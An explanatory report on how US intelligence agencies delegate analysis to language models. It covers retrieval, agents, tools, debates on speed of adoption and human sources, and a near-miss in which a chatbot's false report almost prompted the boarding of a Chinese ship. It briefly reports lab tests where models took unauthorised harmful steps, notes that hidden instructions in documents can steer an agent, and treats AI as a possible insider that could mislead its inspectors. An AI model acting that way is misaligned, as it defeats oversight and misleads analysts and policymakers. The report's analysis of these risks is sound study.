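# Security and Operational Risks of Delegating Intelligence Analysis and Communication to AI

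## How intelligence work is done and what is being handed to AI

Intelligence services collect information that foreign governments and armed groups want to keep secret, and turn it into judgements for policymakers. Case officers recruit and handle human sources, people who secretly give information to the service. Technical collectors intercept communications and photograph military sites from orbit. Other officers gather open-source intelligence from newspapers, company registers, social media and commercial satellite images. Analysts then turn this material into written assessments. The whole sequence, from collection through processing and analysis to dissemination, is usually called the intelligence cycle.

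Over the past few years, intelligence services have begun to give parts of this sequence to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to a prompt. Most public information about this change concerns the United States, especially the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose officials have given speeches about it.

### One report, from the source to the briefing

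In an invented example, an official in a foreign energy ministry meets a CIA case officer in a third country and tells her that his cabinet has decided to cut gas exports to a neighbour before winter. He was not at the cabinet meeting and heard about the decision from his minister the next morning.

The case officer knows the man's name, his job, his debts and his grudge against the minister. She first asks about his access: how he knows, who else knows, and whether he has seen anything on paper. She also has to consider why he is talking. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, lists the classic motives of a source as money, ideology, compromise and ego in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). Sources also invent things. They may have lost their access and fear that the service will drop them, or want more pay, or be working for the other side. So a service tests a source over time by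 comparing what he said last year with what then happened. The case officer usually does not know what other sources have told her colleagues about the same cabinet. This can be useful, because she cannot steer the man towards an answer she has never heard.

She then writes two cables. The first goes to the few people who manage the case and covers the meeting place, the man's state of mind and his pay, with a code name in place of his own. The second reports the cabinet's decision on gas. At headquarters a reports officer edits the second cable, removes details that could identify the man, and sends it on with a short description of him, such as "an official with indirect access to cabinet decisions, whose earlier reporting has mostly proved accurate". At the CIA, the Directorate of Operations handles all the work up to this point. According to the former officers' association AFIO, the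 Directorate of Analysis then critically examines this raw reporting, along with reporting from other agencies and open-source material.

The analyst has material the case officer lacks: an intercepted call between two pipeline engineers, a satellite image of a compressor station, the ministry's published maintenance schedule, and last winter's assessment. The analyst checks whether these fit together and whether something more ordinary than a political decision would explain them. The analyst can't see the source's name, and won't know about the source's grudge unless the reports officer mentioned a possible bias. The analyst then writes a paper that opens with a key judgement, a main conclusion with a probability or a level of confidence attached, such as "the government will probably cut exports by December". Supervisors and other agencies comment on the draft.

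The policymaker comes last, and may have a few minutes with a briefer and a page of text. She can ask how solid the judgement is, but she will probably not learn that all of it rests on one man's account of what his minister told him, unless the analyst wrote that down or the briefer knows it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that at this stage the alternative hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered "do not travel with the document".

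### Why the name stays behind

Intelligence services guard their "sources and methods", the people and techniques behind a piece of intelligence, more closely than most of the information itself, because exposure can end a collection programme or get someone killed. If a hostile service catches a case officer meeting a source, the officer may simply be expelled, but Mulligan writes that imprisonment is "the gentlest outcome" for the source. Each extra person who knows a name is another person an adversary can bribe, hack or overhear. Harold Nicholson sold Moscow the names of CIA trainees, which he knew because he taught espionage technique to recruits.

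Compartments limit that kind of damage. A compartment is a body of secret information open only to people with a specific need to know it, and a high security clearance is not enough to get in. The analyst in the gas case may hold a top secret clearance and still have no right to open the source's file, or to learn that a separate programme taps the energy ministry's telephones. Sometimes the substance of a report has to go into a compartment too. If the minister confided in only one person, anyone in the ministry who reads even one sentence about the cabinet's decision will know who the source is.

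Withholding source details from analysts can lead them to mistake one source, reported through two routes, for two independent sources, even when no one lies. According to a news summary on OODA Loop, an internal CIA review found several occasions on which analysts believed that multiple sources had confirmed data on Iraqi weapons when all of it came from a single source. The operations side had given them ambiguous source descriptions. In 2004 the agency's director, George Tenet, ordered an end to the long-standing practice of withholding details about clandestine sources from the analysts who had to evaluate their information.

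The American remedy was to pass on facts about the source's reliability while still withholding the name. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides for source descriptors like the one in the gas case. Analysts take these from the original report, and an analyst who substantially changes one must note the change and explain it. The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, a short passage in the finished paper on the overall strength of its sourcing.

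### What the standards require of an analyst

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress required regular evaluation of how well agencies followed the rules of sound analysis, known as analytic tradecraft. The resulting rules are in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015 and has since amended. The directive covers every analytic product of every US intelligence agency and sets nine tradecraft standards. The ones on sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives matter most for what follows.

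Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgement and describe whatever affects their credibility, including the age of the information, the source's access and motivation, and possible bias or deception. In their writing, they must distinguish between the reported intelligence, their own assumptions, and their conclusions. If the whole argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain how the judgement would change if it were wrong.

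The directive requires analysts who state a likelihood to choose a term from one of two sets, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
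| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on how much material they have, how good it is, and how well they understand the subject. Under the directive, they may not state both in the same sentence. The analyst in the gas case may write that the government will probably cut exports, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one source with indirect access. "We have low confidence that they will probably cut exports" breaks the rule, and readers could interpret it in many ways.

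Analysts should set out other plausible explanations and name the indicators that would make each more or less likely. For example, the cabinet may want the neighbour to hear of a cut and make concessions, in which case the compressor station will keep running. Analysts should also explain whether their main judgement changes an earlier one, and they must not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

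All of this assumes a person who knows which statements came from a report and which are their own. The directive has no provision on machine-drafted text.

### How a language model handles the same material

A language model computes a likely continuation of the text it receives, a fragment of a word at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It has no list of facts that a user could inspect. Given only a question about the gas decision, it would write fluent prose based on patterns in its training text, and some of that prose might be hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. Intelligence services want answers based on their own reporting, so they commonly use retrieval, which has four steps.

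1. Software cuts the stored reports into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. An analyst types a question. The software converts the question in the same way and picks out the passages closest to it, often with an ordinary keyword search alongside.
3. The software pastes those passages into a prompt, together with the question and some standing instructions.
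4. The model generates an answer from that prompt, usually with references to the passages.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If the search misses the maintenance schedule, the answer will lack the innocent explanation, and its wording will not show that anything is missing. The search also ranks passages by similarity of subject, without checking whether their sources are independent. The ministry official's report, another agency's paraphrase of it and last month's assessment that relied on it would all rank high for a question about gas exports. Unless the passages carry good source labels, the model may well present them as three confirmations, which would repeat the Iraq mistake. References help, but they only show which passages the software supplied, so someone still has to read each passage and check that it supports the sentence.

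Such a system can retain information in four places, which people often confuse. The context is everything the model can use during one session: instructions, the question, retrieved passages and earlier replies. It is lost when the session ends unless the software saves it. Memory, in products that have it, consists of notes that the software stores and inserts into later sessions, so something an analyst typed in March can affect an answer in June. Logs are the operator's records of prompts, passages and answers. Auditors need them, and they can be kept for years after the session, on the intelligence service's machines or a supplier's, depending on the contract. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, but further training on the service's own reports will leave traces of those reports in them.

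Compartments are easier to enforce with retrieval than with training. Retrieval software can check a user's permissions between the second and third steps, so a passage from a compartment closed to that user never enters the prompt. Nobody can filter a model's weights this way. Whatever the model absorbed in training is there for every user, and although it may never appear in an output, no one can reliably remove a single report afterwards.

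All this describes a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits while the person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and can take several steps without a person directing each one. The model's output can be a request to search a database, open a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, the model produces its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. An analyst might ask an agent for a first draft on the gas decision. The agent could then run twenty searches, translate four intercepts, discard most of what it found and write two pages. The analyst would have seen each of those choices when using a chatbot, but with an agent sees only the two pages unless they read the logs. An agent also works with somebody's access rights, and some of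 its tools may change things outside the conversation.

### Tools in use and tools announced

The best-documented American tool is OSIRIS, a platform built by the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Ewbank (2024) describes it as a language model that summarises large volumes of curated public information and answers questions through a chatbot. Specialists use it to navigate the material, and Ewbank states that it does not produce analytic products. According to a Fortune (2024) interview with Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use the agency's open-source application.

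Generative tools are also used on secret networks. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, told a conference in April 2025 that officers were using them on the agency's top secret systems to summarise, search, and suggest ideas, including counter-assumptions to an analyst's own argument (The Washington Times, 2025). That last use relates directly to the directive's standard about alternatives. She spoke of assistants that would go through reporting from thousands of sources only as something she could "imagine".

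Other agencies have their own systems. A June 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that identifies speakers in intercepted communications and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The piece also asserts that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It gives no example, though the claim appears in a passage on imagery analysis, where computer vision has been used for years.

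On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says the agency tested those projects, in areas such as data processing and translation, so the figure of 300 should not be read as the number of AI tools in daily use.

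Accounts disagree on how much people were involved in producing the report. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The Decoder, citing Politico, describes it as fully autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. None of them identifies the report's subject or names anyone who read it before it went out. The host's wording is the most cautious and perhaps the safest to use.

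Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's blog post and a weak source, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations. That directorate mostly issues reports from sources, while analysts outside it write the assessments. If the post is right, the AI did something close to the reports officer's job in the gas case, turning collected material into a document for others to weigh. Directive 203, which governs analytic products, might then not have applied to the report.

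In the same speech, Ellis said the CIA planned to build AI "coworkers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. They would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to look into. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added. That separation is difficult to maintain, because the key judgement is the sentence the policymaker remembers, and choosing its words is a large part of the thinking. Legaltech Monitor reports that automated agents already scan the agency's data streams, whereas Government Executive describes triage as something the new tools would do. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

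The organisation around these plans is changing faster than the public list of tools. CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, counted nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and promised new tools for "every officer in every position", while insisting that people would still decide. He also announced a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's holdings and make them easier to find. Retrieval needs this, but it conflicts with compartments, which exist to make some things hard to find. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered all the agencies to buy AI faster, and that the NSA planned a new centre for AI, with a reorganisation due to reach full capacity in January 2027. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), which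 appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* but is not an official plan, makes a more radical proposal to replace the intelligence cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination all run at once.

Little is publicly known about how intelligence services outside the United States use AI. Semafor notes that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using it by 2024. The campaigning group Privacy International tried to establish what the British services do with AI in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. It lists summarising, translating, profiling and picking out key information from masses of data as "likely" uses, but concedes that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions based on other countries. McMahon (2024) reports that China's intelligence services already use AI to identify foreign intelligence officers.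 For a case officer on her way to meet an energy ministry official, this use by an opposing service may matter more than any other.

### A chain that was already long

William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, defines intelligence as "a delegation by decisionmakers of their senses and sense-making" in *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meeting, so she relies on an intelligence service to find out what was said. In the gas case, she relies on an analyst, who relies on a reports officer and a case officer. They rely on an official, who relies on what his minister chose to tell him. Handing work to AI adds another link to this chain.

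How much the new link matters depends on where it sits. OSIRIS sits between published material and specialists who can open the originals. An AI coworker that drafts key judgements would sit between the evidence and the analyst's conclusion. If an ambassador questions an AI system directly before a meeting, which The Cipher Brief foresees and believes has partly begun, the system replaces the analyst in the chain. At the older links, somebody could go back and ask. The analyst can send a query to the case officer, who can ask the official at their next meeting how he came to know. An analyst can also ask a language model how it arrived at a sentence, but the reply is more generated text and may not match the computation that produced the sentence.

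## Three views of how much to delegate

People who debate delegating intelligence work to AI mostly agree that intelligence services should use it and that humans should keep some final say. They disagree about what to fear most. CIA Director Ratcliffe and several writers with agency backgrounds fear that services will adopt AI too slowly. Others want analytic judgement and contact with sources to stay with people. The former case officer Mulligan mostly agrees with them, although he would give AI many supporting jobs. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Melissa Graves (2026) argues that once an AI system has access to secrets and some freedom of action, a service should watch it as it watches its own trusted staff.

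### The case for moving fast

In his June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe promised that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said that no approach to new technology is free of risk, so the agency cannot wait for one. He did not define a smart risk, but his account of how the agency used to buy technology suggests that he considers long delays a foolish one. Acquiring a new tool for the whole agency took as long as 24 months, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. The process often lasted three years or longer, and by then the tool was out of date. Ratcliffe wants the agency to complete most acquisitions within six months. He did not say how much of the security assessment remains in the faster process, which matters because the assessment is when the agency would find flaws in a tool.

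The speech gives only part of the reasoning. With what other supporters of fast adoption add, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A service receives more material than its people can read, and the amount keeps growing.
2. The side that makes best use of its material will usually beat the side that merely collects the most.
3. Rival services are taking up AI, some of them under fewer legal limits.
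4. A service that holds back therefore falls behind even when nothing visibly goes wrong.
5. Work done with AI leaves records, so a service can find its mistakes and correct them as it goes.

The conclusion is that a service should adopt AI quickly and put up with some early mistakes.

SCSP, the think tank that hosted Ellis's April speech, states the second premise almost in those terms in its account of the event. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), the article in the CIA's journal that proposes replacing the intelligence cycle, sets out the most ambitious plan based on that premise. Rachel Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors are strategists in the agency office she once directed. The article describes three phases. First, AI takes over repetitive work while officers check its output. Next, officers and AI develop hypotheses together. In the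 last phase, AI monitors world events, finds opportunities to influence an adversary and acts on them, while people oversee it and keep the final decisions. Teams of officers and AI systems could act within their mission without asking superiors to approve each decision.

Grunspan and colleagues concede that all this depends on substantial advances in AI. They want research to begin anyway because they think more adaptable adversaries will otherwise pull ahead. In their last phase, the system would go well beyond reading reports faster and would exploit openings itself. A bad summary can be corrected before anyone relies on it, but a system that exploits openings will already have acted against another country by the time anyone finds a mistake.

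A service can also lose its readers. In *Agile Analysis*, the former senior CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier (2023) wrote about what many call the "democratization of intelligence". Companies that study commercial satellite images led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022, and companies can now intercept signals from space. Schlickenmaier warned that institutions that do not invest in disruptive innovation become obsolete when the technology around them changes, and that without change American intelligence could become obsolete "before it knows it". His *Software-Defined Intelligence* offers a new way of thinking about the whole craft, with six components and a set of investments and policy changes.

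An intelligence service's obsolescence is a security risk only if policymakers turn to something worse. Supporters of fast adoption can argue that they would, since an official who tires of waiting for the service's paper and asks a commercial chatbot will get an answer that uses no secret reporting.

The argument about rivals is more direct because it concerns the safety of sources. *The Digital Case Officer*, published by the think tank SCSP in 2025 after workshops with serving and former officials, lawyers and people from the AI industry, starts from surveillance. Telephones, bank cards and cameras leave a permanent trail, and face recognition can connect an officer's alias to old photographs under her real name. A case officer who meets the energy ministry official exactly as her predecessor would have done ten years ago therefore takes a bigger risk. If that is right, a service cannot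 avoid danger by keeping its current methods.

SCSP adds that China and other adversaries are already moving to deploy AI for human intelligence and have "no constraints around data exploitation". It expects them to search for possible recruits inside American agencies. It also thinks they will probably examine their own cleared officials for the weaknesses that Western software would look for, and so find them before Western services do. Much of this is forecast. McMahon's report that Chinese services already use AI to identify foreign intelligence officers is closer to evidence, but it concerns catching spies and is little guide to whether China's analysis has improved.

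The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by people who build intelligence programmes for a largely commercial market, argues in detail for the premise about records, although critics usually accuse AI of being opaque. An analyst who reads a cable and decides to ignore it usually leaves no record of the decision. With suitable software, the analyst can immediately record how reliable the source is, how much weight the report deserves and which explanation it supports. Nobody may revise these judgements afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the service can score the forecast and trace a failure to the weight given to a particular report.

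The article suggests Brier scoring for this. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability an analyst gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the gas case, an analyst who gives a 70 per cent chance of a cut by December scores 0.09 if the cut comes and 0.49 if it does not. An analyst who writes only "probable", which covers 55 to 80 per cent under Directive 203, could score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20 if the cut comes and from 0.30 to 0.64 if it does not. A service that wants to learn from its scores therefore needs analysts to record a numerical probability alongside the word.

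The Cipher Brief article acknowledges that recording judgements makes error measurable but does not by itself make anyone more accurate, and that its writers do not yet have a long track record. More importantly, the judgements they record are the analyst's. They use software to handle scale and leave judgement to people because they do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

The claim that machine work leaves a fuller record than human thought is sound for actions but doubtful for reasons. An agent's logs can show that it never opened the pipeline maintenance schedule, while no such log exists for an analyst's attention. But the agent's logs may not show why it passed over the schedule. SCSP describes an imaginary recruiting system whose exchanges are "fully auditable", but the phrase comes from a short piece of fiction that SCSP had a language model write. In the same document,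 SCSP warns that opaque models can make it hard to explain why software picked a particular person as a target.

Correcting course also requires rules for what counts as a mistake. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, Ellis has said that analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. So the agency is working out its rules as the tools come into use, roughly as Ratcliffe promised.

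None of these writers wants AI to make the most important decisions. SCSP would require an accountable person to have the final judgement on recruiting sources, giving them tasks, and anything that puts them at serious risk. But human control can take quite different forms. Insurance Journal (2026) noted in its report on Ratcliffe's speech that official guidelines did not directly specify how much human involvement AI tools would require. It also described revised Pentagon principles on choosing battle targets, under which AI could start an action while a person monitors it. Under current practice, a person takes the first step. Monitoring is harder than approving each step, because the person has to notice in time that an action already under way should stop.

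### The case for keeping judgement and source contact with people

Schlickenmaier and Mulligan both look at commercial satellites. Schlickenmaier concludes that intelligence services must change how they produce their reports, and Mulligan concludes that they will need human sources more than before.

Mulligan's argument is about marginal value, meaning how much one more unit of something adds to what a service already has. Technology spreads, so capabilities that were once restricted become widely available. Only governments and rich companies could once afford strong encryption, and now anyone can download it free. Anyone can also hire a commercial satellite that takes pictures at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. He expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection cheap too, so that more countries will collect at close to the American standard. A capability gives no advantage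 once everyone has it. Human sources remain hard to recruit and run, so their reports stay scarce, and an additional one is worth more by comparison.

In the gas case, the neighbouring country can buy the same image of the compressor station and run similar software on it, but it can't buy a record of the official's conversation with his minister.

Mulligan compares this with betting on horses under a system in which gamblers compete only against one another. The best gamblers used to rely on instinct and could tell when a horse was slightly lame. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models took enormous profits from them. Today every serious gambler has these models and still needs them, but the odds already reflect the models' predictions, so the small remaining advantage increasingly comes from instinct again.

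Mulligan's argument requires less than it may seem to. He accepts that intelligence derived from AI might be better overall than human reporting, and that the total supply of human reporting might shrink. He assumes that AI brings no catastrophe and that people keep access to some secrets worth having, such as the intentions of foreign leaders and information on computers with no network connection.

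Mulligan has a further argument that would hold even if technical collection stayed expensive. Suppose officials in some country make 20 telephone calls a day that are worth intercepting, and their security service uses AI to generate ten fakes for every real one. Foreign listeners now collect 220 calls, of which one in eleven is real. The rest contain carefully chosen lies, so the listeners might be better off with no intercepts at all. A human source in the ministry may know that a certain call took place without knowing what was said. The listeners need both, because the intercept supplies the content and the source gives them a reason to believe it. Mulligan acknowledges that AI also helps dishonest sources invent material, but he expects a service to be able to cope with a limited number of people whom it can test over years.

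Mulligan offers a simple model of why floods of persuasive text should make readers harder to convince. A message has a part that depends on the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and the reader sees only their sum. The larger the persuasive part, the less the message should change her mind. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cabinet has decided to cut exports, and then reads an intercepted email that reports the decision. If such an email is four times as likely to turn up when the decision is real as when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 63 per cent. If convincing fakes are so common that the email is only one and a half times as likely to turn up when the decision is real, she should raise it only to about 39 per cent.

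Deception is also one of the main reasons for keeping analytic judgement with people. In intelligence, unlike most fields, somebody has often arranged the data to mislead the analyst. The energy ministry could stage telephone calls for foreign listeners, or keep a compressor running whenever a satellite passes. The analyst has to ask who would want her to believe what she is reading, and sometimes she should be less confident because the evidence fits together too neatly. Ordinary retrieval doesn't include these checks, and a lie designed to answer her question will rank high in the search results.

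The other reason is that novel events are hard to predict from past data. Software can count tanks at a depot, but it is harder to predict whether a cabinet will cut gas exports in December, since the ministers may not have decided yet. A model trained on past text reproduces what usually happens, while intelligence failures tend to come from unusual events. Mulligan endorses the view that no amount of data will make novel events predictable when so many rivals and allies are affecting one another at once. Supporters of fast adoption point out how often analysts miss novel events too. The reply is that an analyst who knows the country's history, its language and the minister's fears can still draw on that knowledge when past patterns stop holding. Unlike a model, she is also accountable for her conclusion.

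These premises imply a division of labour in which AI sorts and translates material and writes first summaries, while people decide which sources to believe, what the material means and how much uncertainty to report.

The marginal-value argument supports human sources better than it supports human case officers. If the official's report about his minister becomes more valuable, it is valuable whether a person or an AI received it. Mulligan defends the human officer on the separate ground that electronic messages are becoming less trustworthy, which favours older methods of contact that use no electronics. SCSP, despite its impatience, agrees that trust between people is hard to replace, and quotes Richard Moore, then head of MI6, on the "extraordinary bond that allows one person genuinely to confide in another". Yet SCSP also imagines AI carrying on hundreds of early conversations with possible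 sources at once. If that worked, and rivals could do it too, recruitment would become easier for everyone, and the scarcity that Mulligan's argument depends on would start to disappear.

Mulligan also wants case officers to use AI. He would have it help choose meeting sites, with a person adding her own choices because the other side may run the same software. He suggests that AI-controlled drones could check sources' claims about where they work and how they live. Before a meeting, a language model could advise an officer on which topics to avoid, which objections to expect and how to dress. He also proposes that an "AI officer" handle the first contact with walk-ins, people who turn up unannounced offering secrets, because most of them are useless or dangerous. Any walk-in who became a long-term source would then have dealt with a machine first.

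### The case for treating AI as an insider

Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating spying and betrayal against one's own service, has until now dealt with people. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, wants to extend it to AI systems. She begins with laboratory tests in which some models took harmful steps that nobody had authorised, but her argument would also apply to models that never do this, as long as they help to draft key judgements, the job Ellis described.

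An AI system in that job chooses which reports to include, which facts to rank as important, and how to frame the uncertainty, all before the analyst begins to reason. If it chooses poorly, the analyst unknowingly builds on those choices, and the policymaker may treat the result as though it came straight from the evidence. A human insider in the same position could do the same damage, and Graves concludes that the service should ask whether the AI system can still be trusted given its access, just as it would ask about the human.

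Graves does not want to treat every fault as a counterintelligence case. A hallucinated answer is an accuracy problem, a failed benchmark is a performance problem, and a model that outsiders can reach through a software flaw is a cybersecurity problem. She reserves the counterintelligence label for systems that the service trusts with secrets and allows to make some choices of their own, that can affect what its staff notice and conclude, and whose process is hard to inspect.

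Several of the tools described earlier fall below that threshold. A program that translates a single intercepted call has access to secrets but very little discretion. OSIRIS works with public material that its users can open themselves. An agent that runs twenty searches on a secret network, discards most of what it finds and writes two pages on the gas decision meets every condition. Whether a system meets them depends on the work people give it, so the same model could be below the threshold in one office and above it in another.

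Graves lists American bodies that already work on related problems, including the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Pentagon office that tests AI systems. In her account, safety researchers study whether models behave well in general, testers check whether a system performs as specified, and cybersecurity teams check whether outsiders have broken in. A system could pass all these checks and still leave out the reports that matter. She therefore disputes the usual framing of the debate as a race and considers how fast a service can adopt AI less important than whether it has grounds to trust it.

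### What the historical cases add

Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence and spied for Moscow for more than two decades, using the access his job gave him. Routine monitoring failed to catch him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames did similar harm at the CIA. He passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had missed, mishandled or explained away the warning signs. Graves concludes from both cases that someone who understands the checks can influence what the checkers see. She thinks a model's written explanation of its reasoning could also look right to an inspector without being true.

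Kim Philby, a senior MI6 officer who spied for the Soviet Union for decades, is the case closest to Graves's argument. He rose to lead the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and was later MI6's chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington. He passed on secrets, but he also worked where British and American officers formed their picture of the Soviet services, and he could see which sources mattered to them and which doubts were beginning to surface. An AI system that helps draft assessments may hold a comparable position, and Graves thinks it can matter there without stealing anything.

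Before the Yom Kippur War began on 6 October 1973, Israel had reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had gained air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Officers read the warnings through this assumption, which Israelis call the *conceptzia*, and underestimated them. The failure involved no traitor, and the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, treated the assumption as central to it. Graves fears that a model could bring assumptions of its own from its training text. For instance, she wonders whether a model trained on the internet's many stories about doom would interpret evidence too pessimistically.

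### Where the comparison with betrayal holds and where it breaks

An AI agent most resembles a traitor like Hanssen in its position inside the network. Stronger perimeter defenses would not have stopped him, and they do not stop an agent that already has permission to read the files. The comparison also holds after discovery. Once a service has removed a traitor, it has to work out which operations and conclusions he affected. It has to do the same when it finds a fault in an AI drafting system, because the supplier can repair the model but, as Graves points out, cannot recall an intelligence estimate.

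The comparison with human spies first fails on motive. As Graves says, models do not sell secrets for money or out of wounded pride, so an investigator loses some of the evidence that can expose a human spy. Ames's spending helped to give him away, and a source on the Russian side helped to identify Hanssen. In both cases the decisive evidence came from outside the office. A model has no bank account, and if no foreign service controls it, no foreign file will mention it. If an adversary had deliberately shaped the model, there would again be a hostile service with a plan, and perhaps a defector who knew about it.

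In exchange, investigators can examine a model in ways they cannot examine a human officer. They can copy it, pause it, study its training data and test it at scale, and researchers can now translate some of its internal activity into words. Graves says the analogy "bends in a useful way" here, and she thinks this raises the standard of care, because a service that could have inspected its model but chose not to will find that choice hard to defend. In the gas case, an investigator could run the same request fifty times, with and without the maintenance schedule in the files, and compare the drafts.

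Scale also matters, because a single model may serve every analyst in an agency, while Philby was only one man. Analysts make different mistakes, and they catch some of them by comparing notes. If they all use the same model, they may share a blind spot and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The Yom Kippur case fits the insider argument least well, but it may be the best example of the most likely AI failure. The Israeli officers were loyal and sincere, so interviews, polygraphs and access reviews would have correctly cleared them and left their assumption in place. They needed somebody with the standing to insist on another explanation, which is a task for analytic tradecraft.

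Graves's threshold is also easier to apply to a system than to a particular mistake. Suppose the draft on gas exports omits the maintenance schedule. The search may have missed it, which is an accuracy problem. Someone may have hidden instructions in a document the agent read, which is a cybersecurity problem. Or the model may favor political explanations over dull ones. The two-page draft would look the same in all three cases, so the service has to investigate before it knows who should handle the problem.

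In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears prefer a different comparison: people should manage generative AI like a human source, which can be brilliant or wrong and always needs disciplined questioning. In their experience, the most dangerous source is the one who convincingly tells an officer what she wants to hear. The comparison fits a chatbot, whose answers an analyst can weigh one at a time. It fits an agent less well, because the service judges a source's report alongside other reports, and an agent may be deciding which reports the service receives.

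### The facts on which the three positions depend

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to a source is tolerable. Much of it depends on factual questions that evidence could settle or at least narrow.

- How much does delay cost? Ratcliffe and SCSP expect a slow service to lose ground to rivals. If rivals gain little from AI, or use it badly, a service can afford to test its tools for longer.
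- Do people who review AI output catch its mistakes? Ratcliffe's promise to correct course depends on it. So does the plan to let AI summarise while people judge, because nobody can weigh a report that a summary has left out.
- Can a service open its holdings to AI and still hide its sources? Fast adoption needs reporting that software can find and combine, and every compartment limits that.
- Does AI make a service easier to deceive? Those who want people to keep analytic judgement expect that it does. The opposite could also be true if software notices inconsistencies that tired readers miss.
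- Will sources confide in a machine, and can they do so safely? SCSP's plans for large-scale recruitment need a yes at least for the early conversations. Mulligan expects personal contact to grow more important.
- Can inspectors find out what a model did, and also why? If logs of its actions are enough, the case for speed becomes much stronger. If inspectors need to see inside the model, Graves's programme depends on methods that are still new. If neither works, keeping the judgement with a person looks safer.
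- Could the service still do its work if the AI became unavailable? A service can reverse a bad decision to delegate only while it still has people who know how to do the job.

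## Does human review catch AI errors before decisions are made?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had supplied the report's central claim. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and officials caught the error before anyone boarded it, but military aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

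### The Chinese ship

The analyst who wrote the report worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), an Israeli account of CNN's story, traces that intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

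Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes part of a CNN story about a report that one source called "entirely false" and said "almost started a war". Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third person said that planes were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation, when they learned that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

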